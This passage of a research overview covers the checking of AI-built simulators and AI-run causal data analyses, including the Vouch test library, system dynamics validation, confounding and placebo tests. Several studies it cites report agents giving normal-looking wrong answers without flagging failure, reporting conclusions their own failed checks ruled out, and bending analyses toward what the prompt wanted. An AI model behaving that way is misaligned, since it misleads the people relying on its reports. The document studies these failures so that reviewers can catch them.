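Tom's outputs must change, but nothing before Monday at 2:00 pm, when he starts the form, may change. Uma's time must therefore stay the same. Sarah's may move in either direction, and here she finishes sooner because her form now reaches the clerk before Tom's. The faulty program fails because it leaves Tom's time unchanged, and the reviewer can see this without working out that the right answer was 4:30. However, a program that moved Tom's time to Thursday would pass, because the rule requires only that his time change, not that it be correct.

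Other changes have their own rules. If a worker is unavailable from 8:00 to 12:00, that worker must not start any task in those hours. If the reviewer removes an application, its records must disappear, and nothing that happened before it arrived may change. Changing the length of a step that an application never went through must have no effect.

Many simulations with random elements take random numbers from a single sequence as they need them, so removing one application gives every later application different numbers. The runs with and without that application then differ for reasons unrelated to the change. The usual solution is to tie each random number to a particular application and step, so that both runs use the same ones.

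### How Vouch decides whether to accept an answer

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues built tests like these into Vouch, a software library that accepts or rejects a simulator's answer to a single what-if question. It checks how the simulator handles that kind of change and never examines the answer itself.

Vouch first has an LLM turn a what-if question into a structured change. One such question is when a certain case would end if Technician 7 were unavailable from 8:00 to 12:00 on the first day of Run 11. The structured version lists the run, the type of change, the worker, the hours and the outcome to report. Ordinary code then checks these details against the document that describes the process, and rejects requests with an unknown worker or an impossible time. The code can't detect a plausible misreading, such as the right worker with the wrong hours.

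Next comes a history check on the run in question. The program must reproduce every recorded outcome of that run exactly.

Vouch then tests the type of change the question is about. For a question about form times, it changes the form times of up to two other applicants, as in the example with Tom. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues wrote one test by hand for each type of change, based on the rules stated in the document.

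Finally, Vouch saves the test results. If a program fails a test, Vouch doesn't answer later questions about the same type of change to the same target, such as a particular machine or step. It reuses a passing result only within the same run and repeats the tests when the records or rules change.

The complete rule for accepting program P's answer to question q about run r is

Trust(P, q) ⇔ C(q) ∧ H(P, r) ∧ ¬F(P, k) ∧ (∀t ∈ T: o(t) ≠ fail) ∧ (∃t ∈ T∖N: o(t) = pass)

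In words, Vouch accepts the answer only if all of these conditions hold:

- C(q): the structured change matches the document.
- H(P, r): the program reproduces the run's history.
- ¬F(P, k): the record contains no earlier failure for this type of change and target, k.
- No test t in the set T for this question has the outcome o(t) = fail.
- At least one test passed that was not in N, the tests in which nothing should change.

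The last condition matters because a program that ignores an input passes every test in which nothing should change. The loan program meets the first three conditions the first time someone asks about a form time, but fails the test that adds an hour.

### What Vouch caught

The researchers tested Vouch on 547 questions about loan applications, a pharmacy, manufacturing and IT operations. Five LLMs wrote 86 programs using three program-generation platforms. Separate reference simulators provided the correct answers, which the researchers checked against independently written code. Of the questions, 91 were about rule changes. The main results cover the other 456, and each program was given only those from the domain it was built for.

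Two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, wrote 62 of the programs. Pairing each program with its questions gives 7,056 pairs, and the programs gave an answer for 90.0% of them. The table shows how many wrong answers passed each check.

| Platform | Programs | Wrong answers | Left by the history check | Left by Vouch | Pairs accepted by Vouch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTF-Tools (revised version) | 24 | 243 | 202 | 0 | 70.5% |
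| DEVS-Gen | 22 | 34 | 5 | 5 | 78.2% |
| Coding agent | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.9% |
| All | 62 | 277 | 207 | 5 | 80.1% |

The main reported result is that Vouch removes 97.6% of wrong answers, measured from the 207 that passed the history check rather than the original 277. The 80.1% is a share of all pairs, including those without an answer. Vouch accepted about 89% of the answers that the programs gave.

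Of the 277 wrong answers, 195 followed a change in routing probabilities, which set how often cases take each path through the process. In the documents, a random number determines each case's route. A case with the number 0.5 would take the first route if that route had a probability of 60%, but a different route if the probability fell to 30%. The recorded probabilities never varied, so the history check could not show whether a program used them.

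One what-if question was when a loan case would end if 30% of cases took one route at a certain decision and 70% took the other. All six of the Claude-built loan programs from OTF-Tools passed the history check and gave 47,253 seconds (about 13 hours), the same as in the records. The correct answer was 207,014 seconds (more than 57 hours). Vouch checked another case, which had to switch routes under the new probabilities because of its random number. None of the programs changed that case's records, so Vouch declined their answers.

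Changing some inputs and checking for a reaction was much less effective. A reduced version of Vouch, which applied the add-an-hour kind of test to randomly chosen types of change, let 205 wrong answers through, only two fewer than the history check. The full version did better because it had specific tests for routing and workers. A reviewer without Vouch could list the inputs that never vary in the records, since a history check provides no evidence about them, and then write a test for each one that matters to the decision.

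Vouch also did better than some LLM reviewers. On 2,028 answers, Vouch let three wrong answers through, while a Claude Haiku judge that read the code, records and answer let 20 through when it accepted the same number of answers overall. Another Haiku judge could run the programs but did so for only 41.8% of the answers it judged. Claude Sonnet tied with Vouch, though on small samples with very few wrong answers.

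### Where Vouch adds little

Nearly all the improvement came from OTF-Tools. On DEVS-Gen, Vouch left the same number of wrong answers as the history check, and the coding agent's programs made no errors for it to catch. Vouch also helped little with programs by the three open-weight LLMs. About 70% of these programs' answers were wrong, but most of the programs already failed the history check.

Vouch declined 430 of the 6,075 correct answers from the Claude-built programs. In 277 of these cases, the program had failed the history check, so that check alone would have declined them too. Vouch declined another 71 because of its record of past failures. Once a program failed a test of removing a particular machine, Vouch declined every later question about that machine. Repeating the tests for every question instead would have caught the same wrong answers and accepted those 71. It would have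 required 1.92 extra program runs per question instead of 1.54, which seems worthwhile when runs are quick.

The most serious limit appeared when the researchers changed a rule by adding one worker to a team. They updated the document and recorded new runs. The old programs answered 93.9% of questions about these runs, and 47.1% of the answers were wrong. Every program failed the history check on every new run, so Vouch accepted none of their answers. Rejecting everything is safer than accepting answers that are wrong almost half the time, but it doesn't help a manager who wants to know the effect of hiring someone. Another method was more useful. It had an LLM answer each question directly from the document and accepted the program's answer only if the two matched. It accepted answers to 47.4% of the questions, and none were wrong.

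The benchmark also offered more favourable conditions than an ordinary business would. Its documents had a fixed layout and printed every random number behind the workflow records. A real loan office doesn't know the random number that sent an application down a particular route, so it could not run the routing test in this form. As with stress tests of trained predictors, passing doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

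### Extreme conditions and tests of structure

Vouch's tests rely on written rules, but nobody has written down the rules of an epidemic or a housing market. System dynamics, a field that simulates feedback between quantities such as population and births, has tests for such cases. According to *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, Forrester and Senge proposed 17 of them in 1980, covering a model's structure, behaviour and policy implications. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues also cite Sargent (2013) for the principle that comparison with history is just one way to validate a simulation, and that a model is valid only for the purpose it was built for.

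*Model Validation in System Dynamics* (Barlas, 1994) and a 1996 successor, *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics*, arrange the tests in three stages. In the first, the reviewer compares each equation with what people know about the real system, without running the model. This includes checking that the units match without constants added only to make them match. In the second, the reviewer runs the model under changed conditions to look for faults in its structure. The reviewer compares the model's output with history only in the third stage.

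Barlas compares a model with historical data last because accurate output means little if the model's structure is wrong. In this field, an equation that conflicts with a known cause is enough to reject a model, however well the model fits the data.

An experiment in Barlas's 1989 *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws* shows how the second stage works. Barlas simulated an imaginary disease and treated it as the real world. People caught the disease, recovered, were immune for a while and then became susceptible again, which produced waves of infection about 32 months apart. Births made the whole population grow. Barlas then built several flawed models of this world.

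One of them assumed that immunity was permanent, which removed the real cause of the waves. By adjusting population growth and other settings, Barlas still got the model to produce similar waves, because births now supplied enough new people to infect. The output was close enough to pass the usual comparisons with history. Changing the conditions gave very different results:

| Change | Simulated real world | Model with permanent immunity |
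|---|---|---|
| None | Waves on a rising trend | Much the same |
| Nobody recovers | Sharp rise, then steady decline | Waves continue on a rising trend |
| Fertility falls by half | Trend rises more slowly | Time between waves grows from 35 to 60 months |
| No births or deaths | Waves around a constant level | One rise and fall |

The first change is an extreme-condition test, like setting all of a spreadsheet's inputs to zero. The second is a sensitivity test, which checks whether the real system would react as strongly as the model does. The last compares the model with a modified version of the real system, so a reviewer would need data from that version. Each failure also shows where the fault is. For instance, the model's waves disappear when births and deaths stop, so population growth must have been producing them.

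Another flawed model replaced births with a steady inflow of 23 people a month. It passed the sensitivity test but failed the test in which nobody recovered. In Barlas's simulated world, people with recognizable symptoms have no children, so a population full of sick people shrinks, but the model kept adding 23 people a month. When Barlas made immunity permanent instead, the model was nearly right. It produced separate outbreaks, but at constant intervals, while the intervals in the simulated world grew shorter. Barlas notes that whether this difference matters depends on the model's purpose.

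Barlas could compare each model with a "real" system that was itself a program. In practice, a reviewer has to predict the real response from theory, published research or expert opinion. If experts wrongly believed that immunity was permanent, they might not be surprised by the results of a model that made the same mistake.

### When an LLM proposes the structure

AI systems can also build simulators when no document gives the exact rules. In *G-Sim*, Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2025) had an LLM propose a simulator's parts and the links between them from a description of the system. A separate program then adjusted the numerical settings to fit the data. The LLM used a summary of the remaining errors to revise the structure, and the process repeated.

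Researchers tested an epidemic simulator with temporary lockdowns, which were absent from its training data. The lockdowns cut the infection rate to between 5% and 30% of its normal value, and the simulator's predictions followed the delayed, smaller peaks of the true epidemic. The neural networks in the comparison had no infection rate to change, so researchers could not run the same test on them directly.

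The researchers also used a hospital simulator to choose between 400 combinations of extra beds and lockdown dates. The best policy in the simulator was 2,500 beds and a lockdown from day 15, while the true best policy had the same number of beds and a lockdown from day 10. Holt and colleagues call the policies nearly identical, but the reported costs differ by about 12%. Both policies cost the same in beds and lockdown days, so the whole difference comes from patients exceeding the number of beds (7,303 under the simulator's policy and 3,874 under the true best policy).

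These tests do check what-if answers, but the true systems were hand-built simulators, and the epidemic was based on a textbook model. An LLM may have memorized the right structure for such a system, as with the equations in the section on fitted equations. For a less familiar system, the LLM would mainly get feedback about prediction errors and violations of known rules, which may not distinguish between two structures that fit equally well.

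One version of G-Sim also estimates the uncertainty in each numerical setting. Holt and colleagues warn that these estimates assume the simulation's structure is correct. With enough sales records, a similar method could estimate the 5 in "sales = 10 + 5 × advertising" with almost no uncertainty, even if advertising has no effect on sales.

### Simulations of people

The mechanism is harder to test in simulations of people. Researchers traditionally gave each simulated person explicit rules, such as buying a product when its price falls below a certain level. Many now have an LLM decide what each person says and does. The LLM can produce realistic behaviour without anyone specifying the process behind it, so a pattern like political polarization may appear in the simulation for reasons unrelated to its real causes.

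*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* compares this to multiplying numbers with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. The sticks give the right answers, but most people don't multiply that way. The work proposes a scale for what a simulation can contribute to an explanation, illustrated by an imaginary simulation of a social network:

| Level | What the researchers provide | Example |
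|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | LLM-driven users post and reply freely |
| 1 | A defined pattern that the simulation produces | Users' opinions form measurable clusters |
| 2 | A hypothesis about the cause, and a statement of which parts of the program represent which parts of reality | The feed promotes popular posts, and users engage with posts they agree with |
| 3 | Evidence for the hypothesis | Opinions come from surveys, the feed copies a documented platform, and weakening its promotion of popular posts reduces polarization, as in earlier studies |

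At level 1, the polarization could come from the feed, the network of contacts or the prompts given to the LLM. A prompt might produce it directly, by telling the simulated users to be hostile to the other side. What-if questions about the feed make sense only from level 2 on, where the researchers have said what they think causes the polarization.

The levels describe what evidence the researchers have provided, not whether they are right. Almost any relevant evidence moves a simulation to level 3, and each field has to decide how much is enough. The scale is still useful for spotting missing evidence, which is a common problem. In a 2025 review of 35 studies that used LLMs to simulate people, 22 relied mainly on whether the results seemed believable. Even a believable conversation between two simulated people isn't evidence that a thousand of them will behave like a real society.

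Asking simulated people for their reasons doesn't necessarily reveal the mechanism either. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) asked 94 women in India to rate three sunscreens and explain their ratings. Two people might give the same low rating, one because of the price and the other because they doubt the product works, and only the first would respond to a discount.

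The researchers coded each explanation as a set of reasons for or against buying. They then trained a simple model to predict how likely each woman was to buy, on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding the women's own reasons to other information about them and the products reduced the average error from 0.86 to 0.63. The researchers also asked an LLM to predict the reasons without seeing the women's explanations or ratings. On 30 difficult cases, the average errors were:

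| Reasons given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Another woman's, at random | 1.85 |
| Predicted by an LLM | 2.28 |

The LLM often repeated the product's selling points. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, whereas an LLM might list natural ingredients as a reason to buy. But the study was small, and the women explained their ratings after giving them, so their reasons may partly be justifications.

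### Simpler rules and simpler purposes

To test whether the LLM matters in a simulation, *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing it with a simple rule fitted to the same data and running the simulation again. If the overall results are equivalent, within a margin chosen in advance, the LLM adds nothing to the explanation.

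A stricter version of the test replaces the LLM-driven users with ones who make the same choices equally often but ignore one another. Suppose 30% of simulated users post hostile messages, and the researchers think users provoke each other. If independent users who post hostile messages 30% of the time produce the same polarization, the simulation doesn't support that theory. A simple rule that gives the same results could also be wrong, since both versions may match the pattern for the wrong reasons. Taillandier and colleagues have not yet tried these tests.

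Taillandier and colleagues also warn about "physics washing", in which an accurate physical model makes an untested model of behaviour seem credible. For example, an evacuation simulator may have an accurate map of the roads but use an LLM to simulate who panics and where they go. Matching measured traffic flows would be weak evidence that the simulated decisions are realistic, so reviewers should compare them with separate data on how people behave.

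For these reasons, Taillandier and colleagues think current methods can't support precise forecasts, such as predictions of election results. They see more value in training games, where an engaging and plausible character may be enough. They also accept LLM-driven simulated people for generating hypotheses, if the pattern persists with new random seeds, reworded prompts and a different LLM, and the researchers end with a claim they can test on real people.

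*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* describes a case of this more modest use, in which a university's emergency planning team spent a year helping researchers design simulations. The planners doubted the simulations' predictions, even when the simulated people behaved believably. But noticing something wrong in a simulated evacuation reminded them of practical concerns they had not mentioned before, such as wheelchair ramps.

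## Checking the causal reasoning in an AI-produced data analysis

A reviewer can rerun a simulation with a different input, but nobody can go back and give last year's patients a different treatment. So an AI agent that analyses existing records has to compare people who received different treatments. Its conclusion depends on which comparison it makes, and that comparison can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

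### Better in both groups but worse overall

A well-known medical example compares two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients for each. The table shows how many treatments succeeded.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

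Treatment A did better on both small and large kidney stones, yet treatment B did better overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happened because large stones are harder to treat, and 75% of treatment A's patients had them, compared with 23% of treatment B's. An agent that reports a higher overall success rate for B has calculated correctly, but a doctor who chose B for that reason would choose the worse treatment.

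A fairer comparison gives both treatments the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. With that mix, A's success rate would be 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%, and B's would be 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9%. This is one way to adjust for stone size. It gives the right answer if, among patients with stones of similar size, the choice of treatment was unrelated to anything else that affected success.

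Now suppose the same table came from a different study. All the patients start with similar stones, a coin toss decides who gets which treatment, and researchers measure the stones a month later. More of B's patients have small stones by then because B shrank them, which is one of the ways it helps people recover. Comparing only patients whose stones ended up the same size would leave out this benefit, so the overall figures now give the right comparison, and B is the better treatment.

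The numbers are identical in both studies, so no calculation from the table can show whether to adjust for stone size. That decision requires knowing whether the treatment could have affected stone size.

### Estimands, diagrams and colliders

Before checking the adjustment, a reviewer needs to know exactly what quantity the analysis is supposed to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. In the original kidney-stone example, it might be the average difference in success if every patient received A instead of B. In the notation from the first section, with Y as 1 for success and 0 for failure, that is the average of Y under do(A) minus its average under do(B). Based on the adjusted figures, this difference is 5.4 percentage points. For the patients who actually received A, most of whom had large stones, the average difference is 4.8 points, and for those who received B it is 5.9.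 All three figures are correct, but each is for a different estimand.

A causal diagram uses arrows to show which quantities directly affect which others. In the original example, arrows run from stone size to both treatment and success, so stone size is a confounder and the analyst should adjust for it. In the coin-toss study, arrows run from treatment to stone size and from stone size to success. Stone size is then a mediator, meaning the treatment works partly by changing it, and adjusting for it removes some of the treatment's effect from the estimate.

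A collider is a quantity that two others both affect. Suppose a bell rings if either of two fair coins lands heads. The coins are independent, but if the bell has rung and the first coin shows tails, the second must show heads. Looking only at cases where the bell rang creates an association between the coins. The same thing can happen with hospital records that include only patients who returned for a check-up. If patients return because of one treatment's side effects or because their treatment failed, the records will distort the comparison between treatments, even if patients were assigned to treatments at random. Adjusting for a collider in a regression can cause the same problem, as in the blood-pressure model in the first section.

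Leaving an arrow out of a diagram is also an assumption, and sometimes the data can contradict it. For example, if advertising affects sales only by bringing people to a website, and nothing else affects both visits and sales, then advertising and sales should be unrelated among days with the same number of visits. Both kidney-stone diagrams have an arrow between every pair of the three quantities, so no table could contradict either one.

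### Writing the diagram before seeing the results

A causal diagram should be drawn before anyone sees the results, so that nobody chooses adjustments to get a particular answer. The reviewer can then use the diagram to list the variables the analysis should adjust for and compare that list with the agent's code.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* shows how much an agent's conclusions can depend on what the person asking wants to find. The researchers ran 4,946 analyses with four LLMs on three datasets, fixing the hypothesis and the estimand in advance. Some prompts were neutral, some called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, and some told the agent to look for supporting evidence. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the prompt that most strongly encouraged a search for support than with the most sceptical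 prompt. Calling the hypothesis plausible made much less difference.

An LLM auditor read the full record of each run and rejected 57% of runs with the strongest encouragement and 23% of runs with the neutral prompt. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it, so a reviewer should ask for the prompt as well as the code.

An LLM can help draw the causal diagram. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) argues that even memorized facts are useful, because they can supply the links between well-known variables. But most scientific studies also include new variables, and those need closer attention. For instance, an LLM may have no information about what went into a company's "customer health score".

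A simple precaution is to record when each variable took its value. If the company calculated the score after the advertising campaign began, the campaign may have changed it, so the analysis normally shouldn't adjust for it. Adjusting for an earlier variable can also introduce bias, because some colliders come before the treatment. The diagram itself may be wrong, and if it omits an unknown confounder, following it correctly won't remove the bias that confounder causes.

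### How LLMs do on causal questions

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests whether agents can tell what to adjust for and when to decline to answer. The researchers generated fictional datasets from known causal structures and wrote a story for each. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, which increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it, so adjusting for the recorded variables can't remove the confounding. For questions that the data can't answer even in principle, agents score only if they decline to answer.

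On the tasks graded only as right or wrong, including decisions about whether to decline, GPT-6 Astra scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81% and Kimi K3 scored 67%. However, the stories describe what causes what, and most real datasets come without such a description.

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 questions about 139 real datasets from published studies and textbooks. For each question, GPT-5.3 had to specify a research design, including the estimand and the variables to adjust for, and then estimate the effect. It chose the right general type of design for 81% of the questions but got every detail right for only 38%. Even so, 83% of its estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval of the reference answer.

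Some of the design mistakes were harmless, such as using the wrong technical name for the average the model was otherwise set up to estimate (28 cases). More serious ones included leaving out variables it should have adjusted for (42 cases) and including variables it shouldn't have (10 cases). In 24 questions about home visits to infants, the model treated the study as a randomized trial and ignored all 25 background characteristics. Its median error on questions with this type of design was only 4%, so someone who checked only the final number would probably have missed the mistake. With data like the kidney-stone table, the same mistake would reverse the conclusion.

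Agents do worse when they have to decide what to investigate. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, put them in charge of simulated production systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had fallen. An agent could run 15 experiments on about 25 controls, then had to recommend a fix and explain the cause. A fix passed if it achieved at least 90% of the best available improvement:

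(result with the agent's fix − result with no fix) ÷ (result with the best fix − result with no fix) ≥ 0.9

GPT-6 Astra found a working fix for about 53% of the systems, and for 43% it also explained the cause adequately. Claude Opus 5.5 found a working fix for about 37% and also explained the cause adequately for 17%, so roughly half of its working fixes came with an inadequate explanation. When a system had two independent causes or needed different treatment for different subgroups, none of the three leading models fixed it more than 6% of the time.

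### Running the reasonable alternatives

Even with an agreed diagram, an analyst makes many choices, such as how to handle extreme values or which years to include. A specification is one complete set of these choices. Running many specifications shows whether the conclusion depends on a choice that another analyst could reasonably have made differently.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents the same ten years of stock-market data and asked them to test six hypotheses. For the hypothesis about the trend in trading volume, agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both can be right, since dollar volume can rise while the number of shares traded falls. A precise estimand would have prevented this disagreement but not all disagreements, since *Many AI Analysts,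 One Dataset* fixed the estimand and still found effects in opposite directions among the analyses that passed its audit.

Some choices are so small that an analyst may not notice making them. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) traced some differences between LLM analyses to how the code sorted records with the same date, because the order determined which record counted as a person's first.

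Agreement between agents can also be misleading. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, written reviews by other agents barely changed the spread of results. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced the spread by 80 to 99% among those that moved to the same type of measure, but largely because they imitated the reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

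Agents may also favor the same method from the start. All 150 used a straight-line trend as their basic method, while 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions used a different one. The wording of the agents' instructions may partly explain this. Different LLMs often had different tendencies, so running several of them is more informative than running one many times.

Gao and Xiao then built a more systematic process. One agent lists the possible choices, and another rates each as valid, questionable or invalid and picks the method for measuring uncertainty, all before anyone sees a result. A third runs the combinations and a fourth checks the code. They applied it to ten published studies, at a median cost of $56 each, and these are five of the results:

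| Study | Specifications with the published direction | Also statistically significant | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Choice of control variables |
| C | 95% | 3% | Uncertainty calculated at the wrong level |
| D (first outcome) | 99% | 78% | Sample selected using something the treatment could affect |
| E | 22% | 0% | Comparison with groups already treated |
| J | 93% | 47% | Failed placebo test |

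The problem in study C is common. If a policy applies to whole towns, 1,000 customers in ten towns may provide little more information than ten independent observations, and an analysis that treats them as 1,000 independent observations will make the result seem far more certain than it is. Study D's problem resembles adjusting for stone size measured after treatment. The results don't prove that any of the published conclusions is false, and Gao and Xiao warn against using them as automatic verdicts.

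These percentages are not probabilities that a conclusion is true, because they depend on which choices the agents came up with and count near-identical specifications separately. Invalid specifications also have to be removed before the rest are summarized. In the kidney-stone data, treatment A is 5.4 points better with adjustment and 4.6 points worse without it. The average, a 0.4-point advantage for A, is wrong under both causal diagrams.

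If every specification leaves out the same confounder, they can all agree and still be wrong. Study J comes close to this. Of the 91 specifications that supported its conclusion, only one passed a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

### Looking for effects that shouldn't exist

Suppose an agent finds that people who take a vitamin have 20% fewer heart attacks. The reviewer asks it to run the same analysis on injuries to car passengers, which the vitamin can't prevent. If people who take it also have 20% fewer of those injuries, they probably differ from other people in some way the analysis missed, such as being wealthier or more cautious. Passenger injuries are a negative control outcome, which is an outcome that the treatment can't affect but the suspected confounders can.

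Both parts of that definition are assumptions. If the vitamin improved drivers' eyesight, it might prevent some injuries. And if the confounder is diet, which affects the heart but not the risk of a car crash, the analysis will pass the test and still be wrong. The reviewer also can't subtract the false effect from the main result, because a confounder may affect the two outcomes by different amounts.

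Placebo dates are useful for checking before-and-after comparisons. Suppose a retailer launches a loyalty scheme in one city in 2026, and sales there rise from 90 to 100 while sales in a second city stay at 60. A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the change in the second city from the change in the first, which gives an effect of 10. This analysis assumes parallel trends, meaning that sales in both cities would have changed by the same amount without the scheme. A reviewer can check this assumption by rerunning the analysis as if the scheme had begun a year earlier. If sales in the first city had already risen from 80 to 90 in 2025, while sales in the second stayed at 60, the analysis gives the same effect of 10 before the scheme existed.

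In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) list the evidence that such a study should report and use an LLM to look for it. They warn that a statistically insignificant difference in earlier trends may only mean that there were too few data to detect a real difference. For example, a placebo estimate of 8 with a margin of error of 12 is compatible with zero, but also with a false effect as large as the 10 credited to the scheme. The placebo date should also come before the scheme is announced, since customers may change their behaviour before it starts.

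A placebo group is one that the treatment didn't reach, such as business customers who couldn't join the scheme. If their purchases also rose in the first city, something other than the scheme probably raised them. The test assumes that the scheme didn't affect business customers indirectly, and that anything else affecting ordinary customers would have affected them too. It can miss a cause that affected only ordinary customers, such as a competitor closing in the same month as the launch.

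The reviewer should choose these tests, because an agent could run many and report only the ones that pass. The code needs checking too. In one of Gao and Xiao's assessments, an agent built a placebo test contaminated by the real effect, as would happen if the "before" period included some weeks after the launch. Another agent caught the mistake, which would otherwise have produced plausible numbers.

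### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

No test can rule out every unmeasured confounder, but a reviewer can calculate how strong one would need to be to explain the result. Suppose a treatment seems to double the risk of some outcome, a risk ratio (RR) of 2. If a confounder is *a* times as common among treated people and multiplies the risk by *b*, the largest risk ratio it can create by itself is

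a × b ÷ (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the strength at which a confounder could explain the whole result if *a* and *b* were equal. Setting both to E gives E² ÷ (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. To fully explain this result, a hidden confounder would have to be at least 3.41 times as common among treated people and multiply the risk by at least 3.41, after the analysis adjusts for the measured variables. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst uses 1 ÷ RR instead.

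In the kidney-stone example, treatment A fails in 77 of 350 cases and treatment B in 61 of 350, so the unadjusted risk ratio for failure is 1.26 and the E-value is 1.84. Large stones are 3.3 times as common among A's patients, and they multiply the risk of failure by 3.9 with treatment A and 2.3 with treatment B. These ratios all exceed 1.84, so stone size is strong enough to explain A's apparent disadvantage, and a reviewer who knew this would not trust the unadjusted result.

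An agent can calculate an E-value in a second, but whether 3.41 is reassuring depends on how strong the plausible confounders are in that field. The reviewer should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1, since the true risk ratio may be smaller than the estimate. An E-value covers only confounding, so a high one doesn't rule out errors from a collider, a bad measurement or a mistake in the code.

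### Silent errors in the data preparation

An analysis can go wrong before it reaches any causal question. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks. It scored zero in 580 runs, and 405 of those were what the paper calls silent errors, in which the agent delivered a normal-looking but wrong answer without reporting any failure. On one task, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side but didn't specify how to match the rows, so the software paired every row with every other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows.

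Their remedy, RADAR, is software that sits between the agent and the data. The agent has to submit each step in a fixed format that names its inputs and outputs. RADAR records details such as the columns, the number of rows and the values found so far, then checks the next step against those records. It would reject the ranking step and prompt the agent to specify how the rows should match. It also rejects a filter for "United States" if the complete list of countries contains only "USA" and "Canada". If only part of the list has been recorded, RADAR lets the step through, because the value could appear in the rest.

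With RADAR, silent errors fell from 405 to 289. The improvement came mostly from steps that combine or reshape data, where the error rate among delivered answers fell from 12.4% to 3.7%. Errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. These choices depend on what the question means, which RADAR leaves to the agent. None of its checks covers which variables to adjust for. For example, an agent could use a valid command to drop every patient without a recorded stone size. A reviewer can catch some of these errors by asking for the number of rows after each step and the reason for every drop.

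### Reports that ignore their own diagnostics

An agent may run the right check, get a bad result and carry on anyway. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 97 tasks based on industrial quality control, which has explicit rules about when to stop. For instance, before studying why a product varies, engineers must check that the measuring instrument accounts for no more than 30% of the variation in the study and can distinguish at least five levels. Many tasks came in matched versions, one with data that passed a check and one with data that failed it.

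Across 13 models, agents chose correctly in 92% of decisions where the data passed the check and 19% where the data failed it. In 174 cases, the agent correctly calculated a failing result and then ran the analysis that result ruled out.

This scoring is strict: it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the final report doesn't use it. Peng and colleagues therefore asked certified experts, who weren't told which model wrote each report, to review a sample from 11 of the models. In 32 of the sampled cases, an agent had taken the wrong route after a failed check. Seventeen of those reports asserted a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action, while the other 15 left out the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. After weighting the sample to represent all such decisions, they estimated that reports relied on invalid evidence 47% of the time when a check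 had failed (interval 31% to 61%).

Telling agents that they could stop raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 23% to 79% in cases where it should have stopped, but lowered it from 82% to 67% in cases where it should have continued. Most other models improved much less.

The presence of a diagnostic in a report is therefore weak evidence that the conclusion is sound. It is better for a reviewer to write down beforehand what each result would mean, for example that a failed placebo test rules out a causal claim, and then compare the report with that list. Having an LLM make the comparison may not be enough, since three LLM judges agreed only moderately with the experts in this study. Asking a more specific question may help. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026), all six LLMs asked about overlap between training and test data in one published paper found it.

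### When the reference answer is wrong

Many of these error rates come from comparing agents' answers with reference answers, which can also be wrong. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had LLMs compare each task's instructions with its reference solution, grading program and software setup. They found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions specified one data file but the reference solution used another. Several rounds of expert review had missed this mismatch.

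In BIXBench, a benchmark for biology, some reference solutions contained choices that the instructions never mentioned. One adjusted for patients' sex, one filtered out some genes, and one dropped two samples. An agent that followed the instructions exactly could get a different answer and be marked wrong.

On 50 BIXBench tasks, five LLM auditors together found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had identified independently, but the best single LLM found only 13. The auditors also raised many other concerns, most of which were minor points or matters of judgement.

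Adjusting for sex may well have been the right choice in the BIXBench task, but neither the agent nor a reviewer could know that from the instructions. If an agent's result differs from a reference analysis, the reviewer should compare the choices behind each before deciding which is wrong. The reference analysis, like the agent's, needs a reason for each adjustment.

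## How often human and AI reviewers find planted errors

A good check can still fail if the reviewer is poor. To measure how well reviewers do, researchers plant known errors in a model, spreadsheet or report. They don't tell the reviewer what the errors are or how many there are, and they may also include copies without planted errors. They then measure the share of planted errors the reviewer finds, called recall, and count how many of the errors the reviewer reports are false alarms.

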